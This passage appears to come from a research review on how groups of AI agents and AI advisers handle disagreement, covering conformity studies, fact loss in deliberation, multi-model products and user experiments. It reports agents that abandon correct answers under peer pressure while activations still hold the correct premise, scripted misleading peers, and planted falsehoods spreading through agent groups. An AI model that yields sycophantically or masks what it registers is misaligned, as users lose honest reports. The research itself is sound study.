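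The number of agents holding a position seems to matter more than their arguments. In another experiment, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers had the right answer. The agent was right 5.6% of the time when no peers had it, 14.0% when one did, 61.2% when two did, and 89.2% when three did. A lone agent with the right answer therefore has little chance of correcting the others.

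Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, found the same pattern in reverse. They had one agent make the final decision after reading responses from five others, some of which were told to argue for a wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. An agent that follows the majority is protected from a single mistaken peer but will also ignore a single correct one. Longer misleading arguments also reduced accuracy more, which is a concern when a synthesizer has to weigh a brief dissent against a long majority case.

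Telling agents to think independently doesn't solve the problem. When Hao and colleagues gave this instruction to the agents most likely to switch answers, fewer adopted wrong answers, but fewer also adopted right ones, and accuracy did not measurably improve. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, instead train a controller to choose which peers each agent reads. They report better accuracy at lower cost, but the controller has to learn from questions with known answers.

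In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, exchanging reasoning did not help the group. The majority was right on 77.35% of the 4,900 questions both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read one another's reasoning, although the exchange used 57% more text. The result may not carry over to mixed groups or newer models. Models differed even in how often they changed an answer without outside influence, from 12% for one to 74% for another.

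### What remains inside an agent that gives in

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still be processing information that points to its old one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for this information inside four models. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers used a "lens", a mathematical tool that translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model is close to producing.

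They first tried to read the agent's preferred answer, a multiple-choice letter, but the method failed a basic check. When they ordered agents to report a particular letter, the lens did not rank the agent's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases. They then looked for an unstated step in the agent's reasoning instead:

1. The agent completes a sentence about, for example, the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer "Madrid", it has to connect the building with Spain, but nobody writes "Spain" in the conversation.
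2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The agent has to answer again. Just before it does, the researchers check whether "Spain" is among the lens's top 100 words, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000 words and word fragments. They run the same check for an unrelated country as a control.

An agent "gave in" if it repeated the peers' wrong answer. In the table, the trace is the share of readings in which the original premise ("Spain" in this example) appeared, minus the share in which an unrelated control word appeared. A trace of 0 means the premise appeared no more often than the control word.

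| Model | Gave in, earlier answer visible | Trace | Gave in, earlier answer hidden | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

In three of the models, agents that gave in still had a clear trace of the original premise. The fourth, Llama, had almost none until the researchers hid its earlier answer.

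When researchers replaced the first reply of each Qwen3.5-4B agent with "(answer submitted)" and left everything else in the conversation the same, the share of agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. A developer who deletes earlier replies to save space could therefore make agents more likely to give in, and a unanimous vote would then mean much less. Llama, however, gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

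How often Qwen3.6-27B gave in also depended on what its peers got wrong. It gave in 49% of the time when they stated a false premise, such as that the Sagrada Familia is in Italy, but only 6% of the time when they accepted the right country and named the wrong capital.

The trace does not establish that these agents secretly believed their first answer. It also appeared in agents that had never given a first answer, so a model can work out the premise by reading the question. Finding "Spain" may show only that the model automatically links the Sagrada Familia to Spain, even as it answers "Rome". A missing trace is equally hard to interpret, because in three of the models the trace almost vanished when a coordinator ordered the agents to state a certain answer, although an order gives them no reason to change their view.

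Ni and Zou also tested whether the model could still use the premise. They added the pattern for the original premise to the activations of agents that had given in. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated premise. The effect was weaker in the larger Qwen model and absent in Gemma and Llama.

The four models are small and open-weight, and the researchers could use only the 3–9% of facts that each model reliably knew. In free debates without scripted peers, only Llama gave in often enough for them to look for the trace, which they found again. But reading activations did not produce a better vote. In the first round of free debate, the answers that the lens ranked highest were less accurate than the agents' stated answers in all four models. Saving each agent's first answer is a simpler way to record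 disagreement, and it also works for commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read.

### Facts that disappear on the way to agreement

A saved answer shows that an agent disagreed, but a reader also needs the facts behind the disagreement. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked such facts through discussions of 710 moral disputes from Reddit and 1,044 public issues from the news. They broke the background to each issue into short factual statements and labelled as critical those that could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, and the group then talked for three rounds. A fact counted as surviving if at least one agent's latest message still mentioned it.

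By the last round, the groups of agents had lost between 22% and 72% of the critical facts, depending on the model, the type of issue and which agents could read each other's messages. Their positions had also moved closer together. Most of the loss came from the interaction. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68% of the critical facts when they all read each other's messages, but only 19% over three rounds without contact.

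Specific details were more likely to disappear than general statements. In the insurance example, a discussion might begin with the corrosion recorded in the plumber's report and end with "the evidence on the cause is mixed". That sentence would be accurate, but the claims manager would no longer know what to check.

Wan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the original issue. It answered yes for 58% of the news issues and 65% of the moral disputes. The figure rose to about 90% or more when the researchers kept only the facts that every agent still mentioned. A synthesizer that looks for common ground can therefore mislead readers even if its summary contains only true statements that every agent accepts.

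Lost facts may lead to wrong decisions too. The researchers chose moral cases with a clear answer, which a single model got right when it had all the information. After discussion, groups got 19.2% of these cases wrong. However, some of the errors may come from the agents' assigned starting positions rather than the missing facts.

The measure also exaggerates the problem somewhat. An agent may leave out a fact because everyone has already read it, and a good summary has to omit something. But a synthesizer that reads only the last round can't recover the missing facts. Giving it the first-round messages as well would be an easy fix.

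Using different models might help less than Wan and colleagues suggest. They credit diversity for the fact that groups combining GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, while groups of three GPT versions kept 36%. But groups that used only Gemini 3 kept 65%, and groups that used only Qwen 3.5 kept 72%, so the mixed groups may have done better because two of their three models were better at keeping facts.

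A lone agent can also have too much influence. In a separate test, the researchers gave one agent in each group false information about a news story and gave the others true but incomplete information. The falsehood ended up in 59% of the groups' final conclusions, although GPT-4.1 could identify every falsehood when it had the full article. The other agents lacked the facts to refute it. A minority report should therefore link each factual claim to its source so the reader can check it.

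### Can someone be told to disagree?

If agents give way too easily, a developer could instruct one of them to object. Wan and colleagues tried something similar by telling agents to be stubborn. The agents' positions stayed much further apart, but the facts disappeared almost as quickly as before, so the instruction can preserve a split vote without preserving the reasons for it.

Human organisations have long assigned people to dissent. The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against proposed saints. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that assigned dissent works as well as sincere dissent, and describes a test of it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All favoured a low amount.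 Each then read messages that appeared to come from the other three members but were scripted.

In some groups, one member argued for a high amount, apparently out of conviction. In others, a member made the same arguments after the experimenter had openly asked them to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the apparently sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides more evenly. Those who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

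In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), participants discussed a management problem and then listed as many solutions as they could. Only a sincere dissenter led them to produce more and better solutions. The study compared this dissenter with three devil's advocates. The group knew that one of them privately agreed with the assigned position and that another disagreed with it, but did not know the third one's view. Even the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument had no such effect, which suggests that uncertainty about what devil's advocates really think does not explain why they are less effective.

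In both experiments, the "sincere" dissent was scripted too. Participants read identical words and differed only in whether they thought someone had asked for the objection. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with a person who is playing a part because they can't change that person's mind. The experiments measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether they reached the right decision, so they can't show that assigned dissent makes decisions worse.

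In *Amplifying Minority Voices*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed a system that let a junior employee privately send an objection to an AI, which would then present it to the group as its own. They expected this to make juniors feel safer. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 96 people in 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who preferred a different option. The groups chose whom to promote or which contractor to hire. In one version the AI made only its own counterarguments, and in the other it also presented the junior's objections as its own.

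| Juniors' average rating (out of 7) | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | AI also passed on the junior's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to speak | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |

Juniors liked having an AI that argued with the seniors, partly because they no longer felt alone in disagreeing, but the final decisions hardly changed. Having the AI pass on the juniors' own views backfired, because the juniors watched the seniors dismiss their arguments as the machine's. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. The ratings are imprecise because there were only 24 juniors, but the senior's remark illustrates a risk of removing a dissenter's name. The seniors gave a colleague's objection little weight because they thought it came from an AI.

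A language model may not stick to an assigned role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) describes tests in which models had to act as advocates while analysing political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make a model stop defending a statement. Models kept to the role of critic more reliably, even when the facts supported the statement. This makes critics more dependable as devil's advocates, but their objections are less useful as evidence because they also object to true claims.

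A short calculation shows the difference. Suppose a group's answer is wrong 20% of the time, and a reviewing agent with neutral instructions objects to 60% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones. If it objects, the chance that the answer is wrong rises to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%.

An agent with orders to object does so every time. The mere fact that it objected leaves the chance at 20%.

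An assigned objection can still contain a good point, such as the corrosion in the plumber's report. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth approves of how one investment firm assigns objections. Before the firm buys a stock, its staff spend several days writing a memo on why the purchase would be a mistake, and then have to defend the memo under questioning. An AI panel could do something similar by having one agent search for the best objection and then asking fresh agents, with neutral instructions, whether it changes their answer. The objection would still be assigned, but a fresh agent that changed its answer would be disagreeing without having been told to.

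## AI systems and proposals that report disagreement

Some AI systems already show users when models disagree. Microsoft and Perplexity each launched such a product in early 2026, both under the name Model Council. Microsoft's gives the user two complete reports and a comparison of them, while Perplexity's merges three answers into one and marks where they differ.

### Two reports and a cover letter

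Microsoft's Model Council is an option in Researcher, an agent in Microsoft Copilot that searches the web and a company's own files and writes long reports. The launch post, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes how it works:

1. A model from OpenAI and a model from Anthropic receive the same question and work on it separately.
2. Each writes a complete report with its own citations.
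3. A judge model reads both reports and writes a short "cover letter". It explains where they agree, where they diverge and what each one adds.

The user can check the cover letter against the two reports. If the letter said only that the reports "weigh the evidence on the cause differently", the insurer's claims manager could still find the corrosion in the report that opposed payment. But busy readers may stop at the cover letter, just as most readers of the Iraq estimate relied on a shorter version.

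With only two models there is no majority, so neither report is a minority report. Suppose each model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If they disagree, one of them must be right, but the user has no reason to favour either until they compare the arguments. If they agree and their errors are independent, they are right with probability

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%.

If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the figure falls to 87%. The two models then agree on 81% of questions, and about one in eight of those shared answers is wrong.

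Users have to choose Model Council from a menu. According to Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, the default is Critique, in which GPT writes a report and Claude reviews and improves it. If the two models disagree, Claude edits the report, and the user receives only the edited version.

In August 2026, Model Council was still available only in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Microsoft had by then postponed the general release from July to December, according to its product roadmap entry *RM553213* (2026). In November the company promoted a setting that automatically selects models for each task, so that employees "don't need to worry about picking the right model" (Spataro, *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, 2026). People who leave that choice to the software have little reason to open the menu and ask for a second opinion.

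### One answer with the differences marked

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026. It was initially available only on the web and only to Max subscribers, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. The system sends a question to three models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0. A synthesizer then compares the answers, resolves discrepancies "where possible" and writes a single answer that shows where the models agree and differ, as AI News reports in *Perplexity Launches “Model Council” to Cross-Validate AI Answers Across Top Models*.

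| | Microsoft | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One from OpenAI and one from Anthropic | Three, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini |
| Main output | Two full reports and a cover letter | One merged answer |
| Who describes the disagreement | A judge model | A synthesizer, after resolving what it can |

A merged answer is quicker to read, but it gives the synthesizer more power. Suppose one of three models identifies corrosion described in a plumber's report and the other two miss it. The synthesizer could resolve the discrepancy by checking the report or by adopting the majority's answer. The user would need to know which method it used, and could not learn this from a note that the models "converged".

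Neither company appears to have published evidence that its council helps people make better decisions. Microsoft advertises its council under the heading "Make decisions with confidence", but the benchmark results in the launch post are for Critique. On 100 research tasks, Critique scored 7.0 points higher than the best system in the paper that introduced the benchmark. A language model graded the reports, and no users took part. According to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026), Perplexity has cited internal data showing that models' performance varies by task. That is a reason to consult several models, but it doesn't show that people use the merged answer well.

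Greater confidence may also be the wrong goal. Thomson Reuters warns executives that combining models "increases consensus faster than it increases truth", although AI News suggests that users can move faster when the models agree.

### Meta Council: a form with a space for dissent

David Liu, an independent researcher, designed a system called Meta Council to stop synthesizers from discarding minority views. Liu (2026), in *Weighted Multi-Expert Synthesis for High-Stakes Decision Support*, describes the procedure:

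1. The user selects a panel of agents, which can all run on the same model. Each agent has a long prompt that describes a profession and the steps of analysis to follow.
2. The agents answer without seeing one another's answers. Each fills in the same form, with a recommendation, a confidence score from 0 to 1, its main considerations, the risks and its "dissenting points". These are points on which a reasonable expert might disagree with the agent's own recommendation.
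3. A synthesizer reads all the forms and writes a document with a recommended action. A separate section sets out dissenting views, with the name, weight and confidence of the agent behind each one.

Most panels include a "safety officer", an agent that looks only for risks and whose opinion counts double. If it fails to answer, the session stops.

The agents never see the majority's view, so they cannot give way to it, and the form makes it harder for the synthesizer to leave out an objection. But the form mixes two kinds of disagreement. An agent that rejects the panel's recommendation is dissenting, while an agent that lists objections to its own recommendation may be doing so only because the form calls for them. In Liu's tests, nearly all of the five agents raised dissenting points when they ran on a small Qwen model, but on average fewer than one did on Claude Haiku. That difference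 probably reflects how the models fill in forms more than how contested the questions were.

Liu compared the synthesis with two simpler methods, a majority vote and the most confident agent's answer. On open-ended questions, a program scored each answer by how closely its wording matched a reference answer. The synthesis scored highest in all three subjects. On medical questions, for example, it scored 0.131, compared with 0.083 for the most confident agent. This is a weak measure of quality because opposite answers can share most of their words, as "pay the claim" and "do not pay the claim" do.

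The multiple-choice results are easier to interpret. The table shows the number of correct answers in three 20-question tests, all using the Qwen model.

| Test | Most confident agent | Majority vote | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | 10 | 16 | 15 |
| Law | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Software engineering | 16 | 15 | 10 |
| Total out of 60 | 41 | 42 | 35 |

When Liu repeated the mixed test with five different panels, the synthesis did better, averaging 79% compared with 74% for voting. But it came last in law and software engineering. Liu suggests that most of the agents lacked the necessary expertise and diluted the correct answers of the few that had it. If so, the system lost correct minority answers in the situation where it was supposed to protect them.

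Liu's evaluation involved no readers, so none of these comparisons tested whether the dissent section helps them. An automatic check marked almost none of the dissenting points as correct. Liu attributes this to the difficulty of scoring free text against multiple-choice answers, which is plausible, but the value of the dissents remains unknown.

The synthesis's confidence score is supposed to depend on how confident the agents are and how much they differ. But in the paper's tables, the average score is 0.50 for every subject and model, whether the synthesis was right 50% or 75% of the time. This looks like a default value and doesn't help a decision-maker.

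Liu built the system, chose the tests and gives a contact address at meta-council.com, so he has a stake in the results. The poor results in law and software engineering are more credible because he had no incentive to produce them. The favourable results need confirmation from other researchers using their own questions. The paper also contradicts itself by listing as a limitation that every experiment used a single random choice of panel, although it reports the test that used five.

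Liu cites some outside support from Council Mode, a similar system that combines models from different companies and reports their agreements and disagreements separately. Its developers found that it reduced false statements by 35.9% on one benchmark, and that replacing the synthesis with a majority vote made the results worse. Like Liu's tests, that experiment measured the accuracy of the output, not what people did with it.

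### Rare diagnoses

There is a strong argument in medicine for keeping a lone model's answer, because a model trained on data from a specialist clinic might recognise a rare disease that the others miss. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY* (2025) proposes a system in which several different models examine the same patient's data. A second stage compares their answers and looks for biases that could explain the differences. The doctor gets a report with separate lists of consensus findings, plausible alternatives and minority predictions that may point to rare conditions.

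The report also documents where each model came from, so a doctor treating a child could give less weight to a dissenting model trained mostly on data from adults.

The difficulty is that rare diseases are rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a certain disease, and a model flags it in 90% of patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. If the model flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is

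(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.02) = 4%.

That might justify a cheap blood test but not a risky treatment. A larger panel also produces more false alarms. If 30 models each independently raise a false alarm for 2% of patients, 45% of reports will contain at least one. Doctors might soon stop reading the list of minority predictions, so the report should give each model's record on similar cases.

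MEDLEY's designers built a demonstration with more than 30 language models and tried it on invented patients. They present it as a concept, not a validated clinical tool.

### Predicting who would disagree

In these systems, the models disagree about what is true or what to do. A different problem arises when people disagree and a single model has to act for all of them. For example, programs that detect toxic comments learn from comments labelled by several people. Developers usually keep only the majority's label, although in some datasets about a third of the labellers disagree with it on a typical comment.

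In *Jury Learning*, an early attempt to keep the minority's labels, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each labeller would judge a new comment. A website's moderators decide who should sit on an imaginary jury, for example six men and six women. The program draws labellers who fit that description, predicts their verdicts, and repeats this with other suitable labellers. It might report that 58% of such a jury would call the comment toxic. It can also show how each juror would vote and find the smallest change in the jury's membership that would reverse the verdict.

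When 18 moderators of online communities designed their own juries, they gave non-white people 2.9 times as many seats as the original dataset implicitly did. The new juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The model predicted individual labellers' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

Unlike a bare count, the jury's votes show a moderator which groups are likely to object. But the system predicts these votes for people who have never read the comment, and it doesn't give their reasons. The choice of jury is visible but can still be unfair, since a moderator who wanted a certain verdict could pick jurors who would deliver it.

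### Absorbing the minority's criticism

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, tries to write a statement that a divided group can endorse. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). It works with small groups that discuss a political question:

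1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system combines these rankings to select the most widely acceptable drafts.
3. The members rank those drafts, and the winner becomes the initial group statement.
4. Each member writes a critique of it.
5. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the members choose between them.

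The study's 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer and less biased. The mediators were other participants, so professionals might have done better. Group members' views tended to move closer together during the process. An analysis of the texts found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

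The minority gains influence over the group's statement but gets no separate record of its view, like an outvoted judge in Luxembourg. Someone who reads only the final statement cannot tell whether the critics still opposed it. This may suit neighbours who need a plan for a shared garden, but it would not suit the claims manager, who has a question of fact to settle. The system also does not check facts, so a revised statement could include a critic's mistake.

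The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public, and have published their code and data.

### Minority text in a model's constitution

Researchers have increasingly come to treat disagreement between groups as information worth keeping. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, apply this idea to the document of principles, known as a constitution, that some developers use to train a model's behaviour. Anthropic, for example, has written one for Claude. Beltoft and colleagues have in mind national models, such as one for Denmark, whose constitutions citizens would help to write and revise. Each provision would have one of three labels:

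- Settled: nobody has a serious objection to the text. Most provisions, including those on human rights, should be in this category.
- Contested: people still disagree after informed discussion. The constitution contains a primary text and one or more minority texts.
- Underdetermined: the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for example because the model will operate in countries with conflicting laws.

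A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement is about values, not facts, and the objection comes from a recognisable group rather than just individuals. Whoever proposes the label has to show that the provision meets these conditions. Suppose religious groups and other Danes remain divided over how a model used in schools should talk about assisted dying. The constitution would then contain both positions and record who supported each and why. The minority text would have the same standing as the primary one, and a later review could make it the primary text.

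Beltoft and colleagues want the same body to draft the primary text and the minority text. They argue that a minority text written by a different body would be systematically worse, and that poor drafting is "a quiet way of losing an argument that was formally recorded as preserved". For instance, a committee with lawyers and model developers could write a precise primary text, while a volunteer group wrote an alternative too vague to train a model on.

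They give no evidence for this, and the opposite danger is just as real. A committee dominated by the majority may write a weak version of a view it rejects, which is one reason judges and European drug regulators who dissent write their own opinions. A citizens' group might lack a judge's skill at this, so the committee could draft the minority text and the group that holds the view could approve the wording. Drafting skill is less of a problem with AI agents, since the same model can write for both sides, but the bias remains if the agent that writes the minority text has seen only the majority's account of the minority view.

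The constitution also has to protect its minority texts from people who abuse the process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, with half the seats reserved for developers, whom they assumed to be honest. In one scenario, bad actors proposed harmful provisions, and the process withstood this until more than 55% of citizens were bad actors. In another, bad actors flooded the committee with false claims that a provision was contested. Few harmful provisions got in, but the false claims filled the queue, and the committee recognised only 46% of the genuine disagreements, averaged over all levels of abuse, compared with 82% when there were no bad actors.

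The simulation did not test whether recording a minority text changes how a model behaves, and Beltoft and colleagues leave training a model on such a constitution to future work. The constitution would not determine how a model uses the two texts. A model could describe both positions to the user, follow the primary text unless an organisation chose the minority one, or refer the question to a person. If every developer made the primary text the default, the minority text would have less influence in practice, despite their equal formal status.

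## How people use advice when the AI advisers disagree

In several experiments, participants received split advice and had to work out whether it was right, which is a different task from that of citizens deciding whether to accept a split court ruling.

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose the insurer's claims manager accepts 80% of a panel's right recommendations and 50% of its wrong ones. If a new display raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the manager trusts the panel more but is no better at spotting its errors. If the display changes them to 85% and 35% instead, the manager has improved at discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

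### Conflict between human experts

People tend to dislike conflicting advice more than vague advice. Suppose two plumbers both tell a manager that the chance of a slow leak is somewhere between 30% and 70%. Their advice is vague, but they agree. If one says 30% and the other says 70%, the manager is about as uncertain but also faces a conflict. In three studies reported in *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999), people generally preferred the vague but agreeing sources. They also judged conflicting sources less credible.

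There were exceptions when the outcome was bad. Preferences were then almost evenly split, and when a bad outcome was very likely, people preferred conflicting sources, perhaps because the disagreement left some room for hope. In both cases, they still found conflicting sources less credible. Smithson suggests that disagreement makes people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas they can agree with two vague ones. Later studies mostly found the same overall preference, according to his review *Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* (2015).

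This gives companies an incentive to obscure disagreement, because users may prefer a synthesizer that turns a clear conflict into "the evidence on the cause is mixed" to one that reports both positions.

Showing both positions risks creating false balance, as journalists do when they give two sides equal space although nearly all the experts agree with one. Northwestern University's *Northwestern research finds ‘bothsidesism’ in journalism undermines science* (2022) describes a study in which such coverage led people to doubt the scientific consensus on climate change. The usual remedy is to report how many experts hold each view. Koehler's *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016) tested whether this works.

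In three online studies by Koehler, participants estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films. Critics had mostly praised five of them and were divided over the other five. Every participant saw a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. One group also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and knew how Koehler had chosen them. This group distinguished less sharply between the two kinds of film. In the third study, it gave the praised films an average of 84 out of 100, compared with 89 in the table-only group, while both groups gave the divisive films about 54. Participants in that study had to rate each excerpt, so they could not skip it. The effect was about half as large in the first two studies, where participants could skip the excerpts.

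Koehler showed 402 people the views of a panel of economists on one of four questions. On one question, 93 of every 100 economists agreed that a carbon tax is an efficient way to cut emissions, five were uncertain and two disagreed, according to his summary, *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think*. Participants who also read one comment from each side saw less agreement among the economists than those who didn't, and were less likely to think there was enough of it to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that they were about a third less likely to believe there was a consensus.

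Koehler proposed several explanations but did not test them. People may find it hard to discount a vivid example even when they know how it was selected, or two opposing comments may pull their estimate towards an even split. Either would affect how people read a minority report. If four agents favour paying a claim and one opposes it, a report with one paragraph for each side could make the panel look more divided than it is, even with "4–1" at the top.

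### Panels of one, three and five AI advisers

Koehler measured what people thought the experts believed. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, measured what 348 people did with advice from AI. Each participant worked on one of three tasks. Using a short profile, they predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. The procedure was the same for each of 50 cases:

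1. The participant gave an answer and rated their confidence in it.
2. They read the predictions of one, three or five AI advisers in turn, each with a short explanation.
3. They gave a final answer and rated their confidence again.

The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time.

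Three advisers helped more than one on two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% on income, and median accuracy rose from 64% to 68% on dating. The size of the panel made no significant difference on reoffending, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. (Some participants saw advisers with human faces, names and a chatty tone, which did not affect accuracy either.)

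When the five advisers split 4–1, participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks, but when the advisers split 3–2, accuracy did not change significantly on any task.

The next table covers cases where a participant's first answer differed from the majority answer of the five-member panel. Each cell shows how often participants switched to the majority's answer, first when it was right and then when it was wrong.

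| Task | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 99% / 80% | 80% / 49% | 31% / 32% |
| Reoffending | 68% / 42% | 35% / 50% | 22% / 16% |
| Dating | 63% / 56% | 43% / 38% | 24% / 33% |

A unanimous AI panel was very persuasive on the income task, even when it was wrong. Participants kept more of their own answers on the other two tasks. Some explained that they could not let an AI take responsibility for judging a defendant, or that an AI lacked the understanding to judge a date.

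A single dissent made people less likely to follow the majority. This helped on income, where it mainly stopped them from following a wrong majority, but hurt on reoffending, where the majority they rejected was mostly right. When participants first disagreed with the majority about a defendant, their final judgment was right 67% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 37% if one adviser dissented. Each figure comes from only about 30 people, some of whom saw few cases of that kind, so the differences between tasks may be partly chance.

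Averaged over the tasks, people who first disagreed with a unanimous panel of three advisers switched to its answer 68% of the time, whether it was right or wrong. If one adviser dissented, they switched to the majority's answer 38% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. Dissent roughly halved how often people switched but made them only slightly better at judging when to switch. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice and fell after a 2–1 split.

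Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that participants treated agreement between AIs as a sign of correctness, and that some also felt social pressure. One participant wrote that when most advisers agreed, "I felt I had to go along." Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the poor results after 3–2 splits to confusion and information overload. Those may have contributed, but a 3–2 vote also contains little information, so even an ideal user would gain little from it.

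They recommend highlighting minority views to prompt users to think again, and laying out the advisers' reasons so that they are easy to compare. They also warn that someone could steer users towards an answer by copying an AI many times to create an "artificial majority".

One important weakness of the experiment is that the splits arose naturally, and advisers tend to split on hard cases. Participants may have reacted partly to the difficulty of the case, not only to the dissent.

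### When agreement means nothing

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, avoided this problem by selecting cases in which agreement was unrelated to accuracy. They asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car three times, using only the photos, only the specifications, and both. The combined verdict was right 75% of the time, both when the photo and specification verdicts agreed and when they did not.

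All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The table shows how often they followed the combined verdict.

| Photo and specification verdicts | Separate verdicts | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Hidden | 70.8% | 62.5% |
| Agreed | Shown | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Hidden | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed | Shown | 69.4% | 53.3% |

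Participants followed the advice more often when they could see that the verdicts agreed, and the increase was slightly larger for wrong advice than for right advice. Seeing that the verdicts disagreed had almost no effect.

Accuracy still rose for the cars on which the verdicts agreed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. Following right advice 9.2 points more often and wrong advice 12.5 points more often changes accuracy by

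0.75 × 9.2 − 0.25 × 12.5 = 3.8 percentage points.

The same change in behaviour would have made participants less accurate if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time. Researchers who measured only accuracy could easily have concluded that the display helped people judge the advice. Participants would have done best by always following the AI, which was right 75% of the time, but the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time.

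Half the participants in each group also received written explanations. These raised accuracy by about three points, again because people followed correct advice more often. Participants did not become measurably better at catching errors.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that agreement looked like confirmation from two sources. But both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. The researchers give several possible reasons why disagreement had no effect. The interface did not tell participants what a disagreement meant, and each explanation supported only its own verdict. The photo verdict also tended to be that the price was reasonable, so people may not have taken it seriously when it differed from the other verdict. The study did not record whether participants looked at the separate verdicts for every car.

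A simpler defence of the participants is that disagreement did not predict errors in this experiment, so they were right not to treat it as a warning. They were wrong, however, to be reassured when the advisers agreed.

The researchers propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining why they conflict, and telling users how much less reliable the advice is in such cases. Telling users that the advice is less reliable requires evidence that conflicts predict errors. Showing the verdicts only when they conflict may not work for long, because regular users would learn that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown separately.

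The results for dissent seem to contradict those of Tsuchiya and Baba because the two studies made different comparisons. Tsuchiya and Baba compared split panels with unanimous ones, while Mishra and colleagues compared showing a disagreement with hiding it. In the car experiment, too, people who saw the separate verdicts followed the advice less often when the verdicts differed than when they matched. When participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment disagreed with a single adviser, they switched to its answer in 43% of cases, averaged over the three tasks. With three advisers, they switched in 68% of cases if the panel was unanimous and 36% if it was split. Most of the gap between unanimous and split panels therefore seems to come from the extra trust that agreement creates.

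### Second opinions and dissenting explanations

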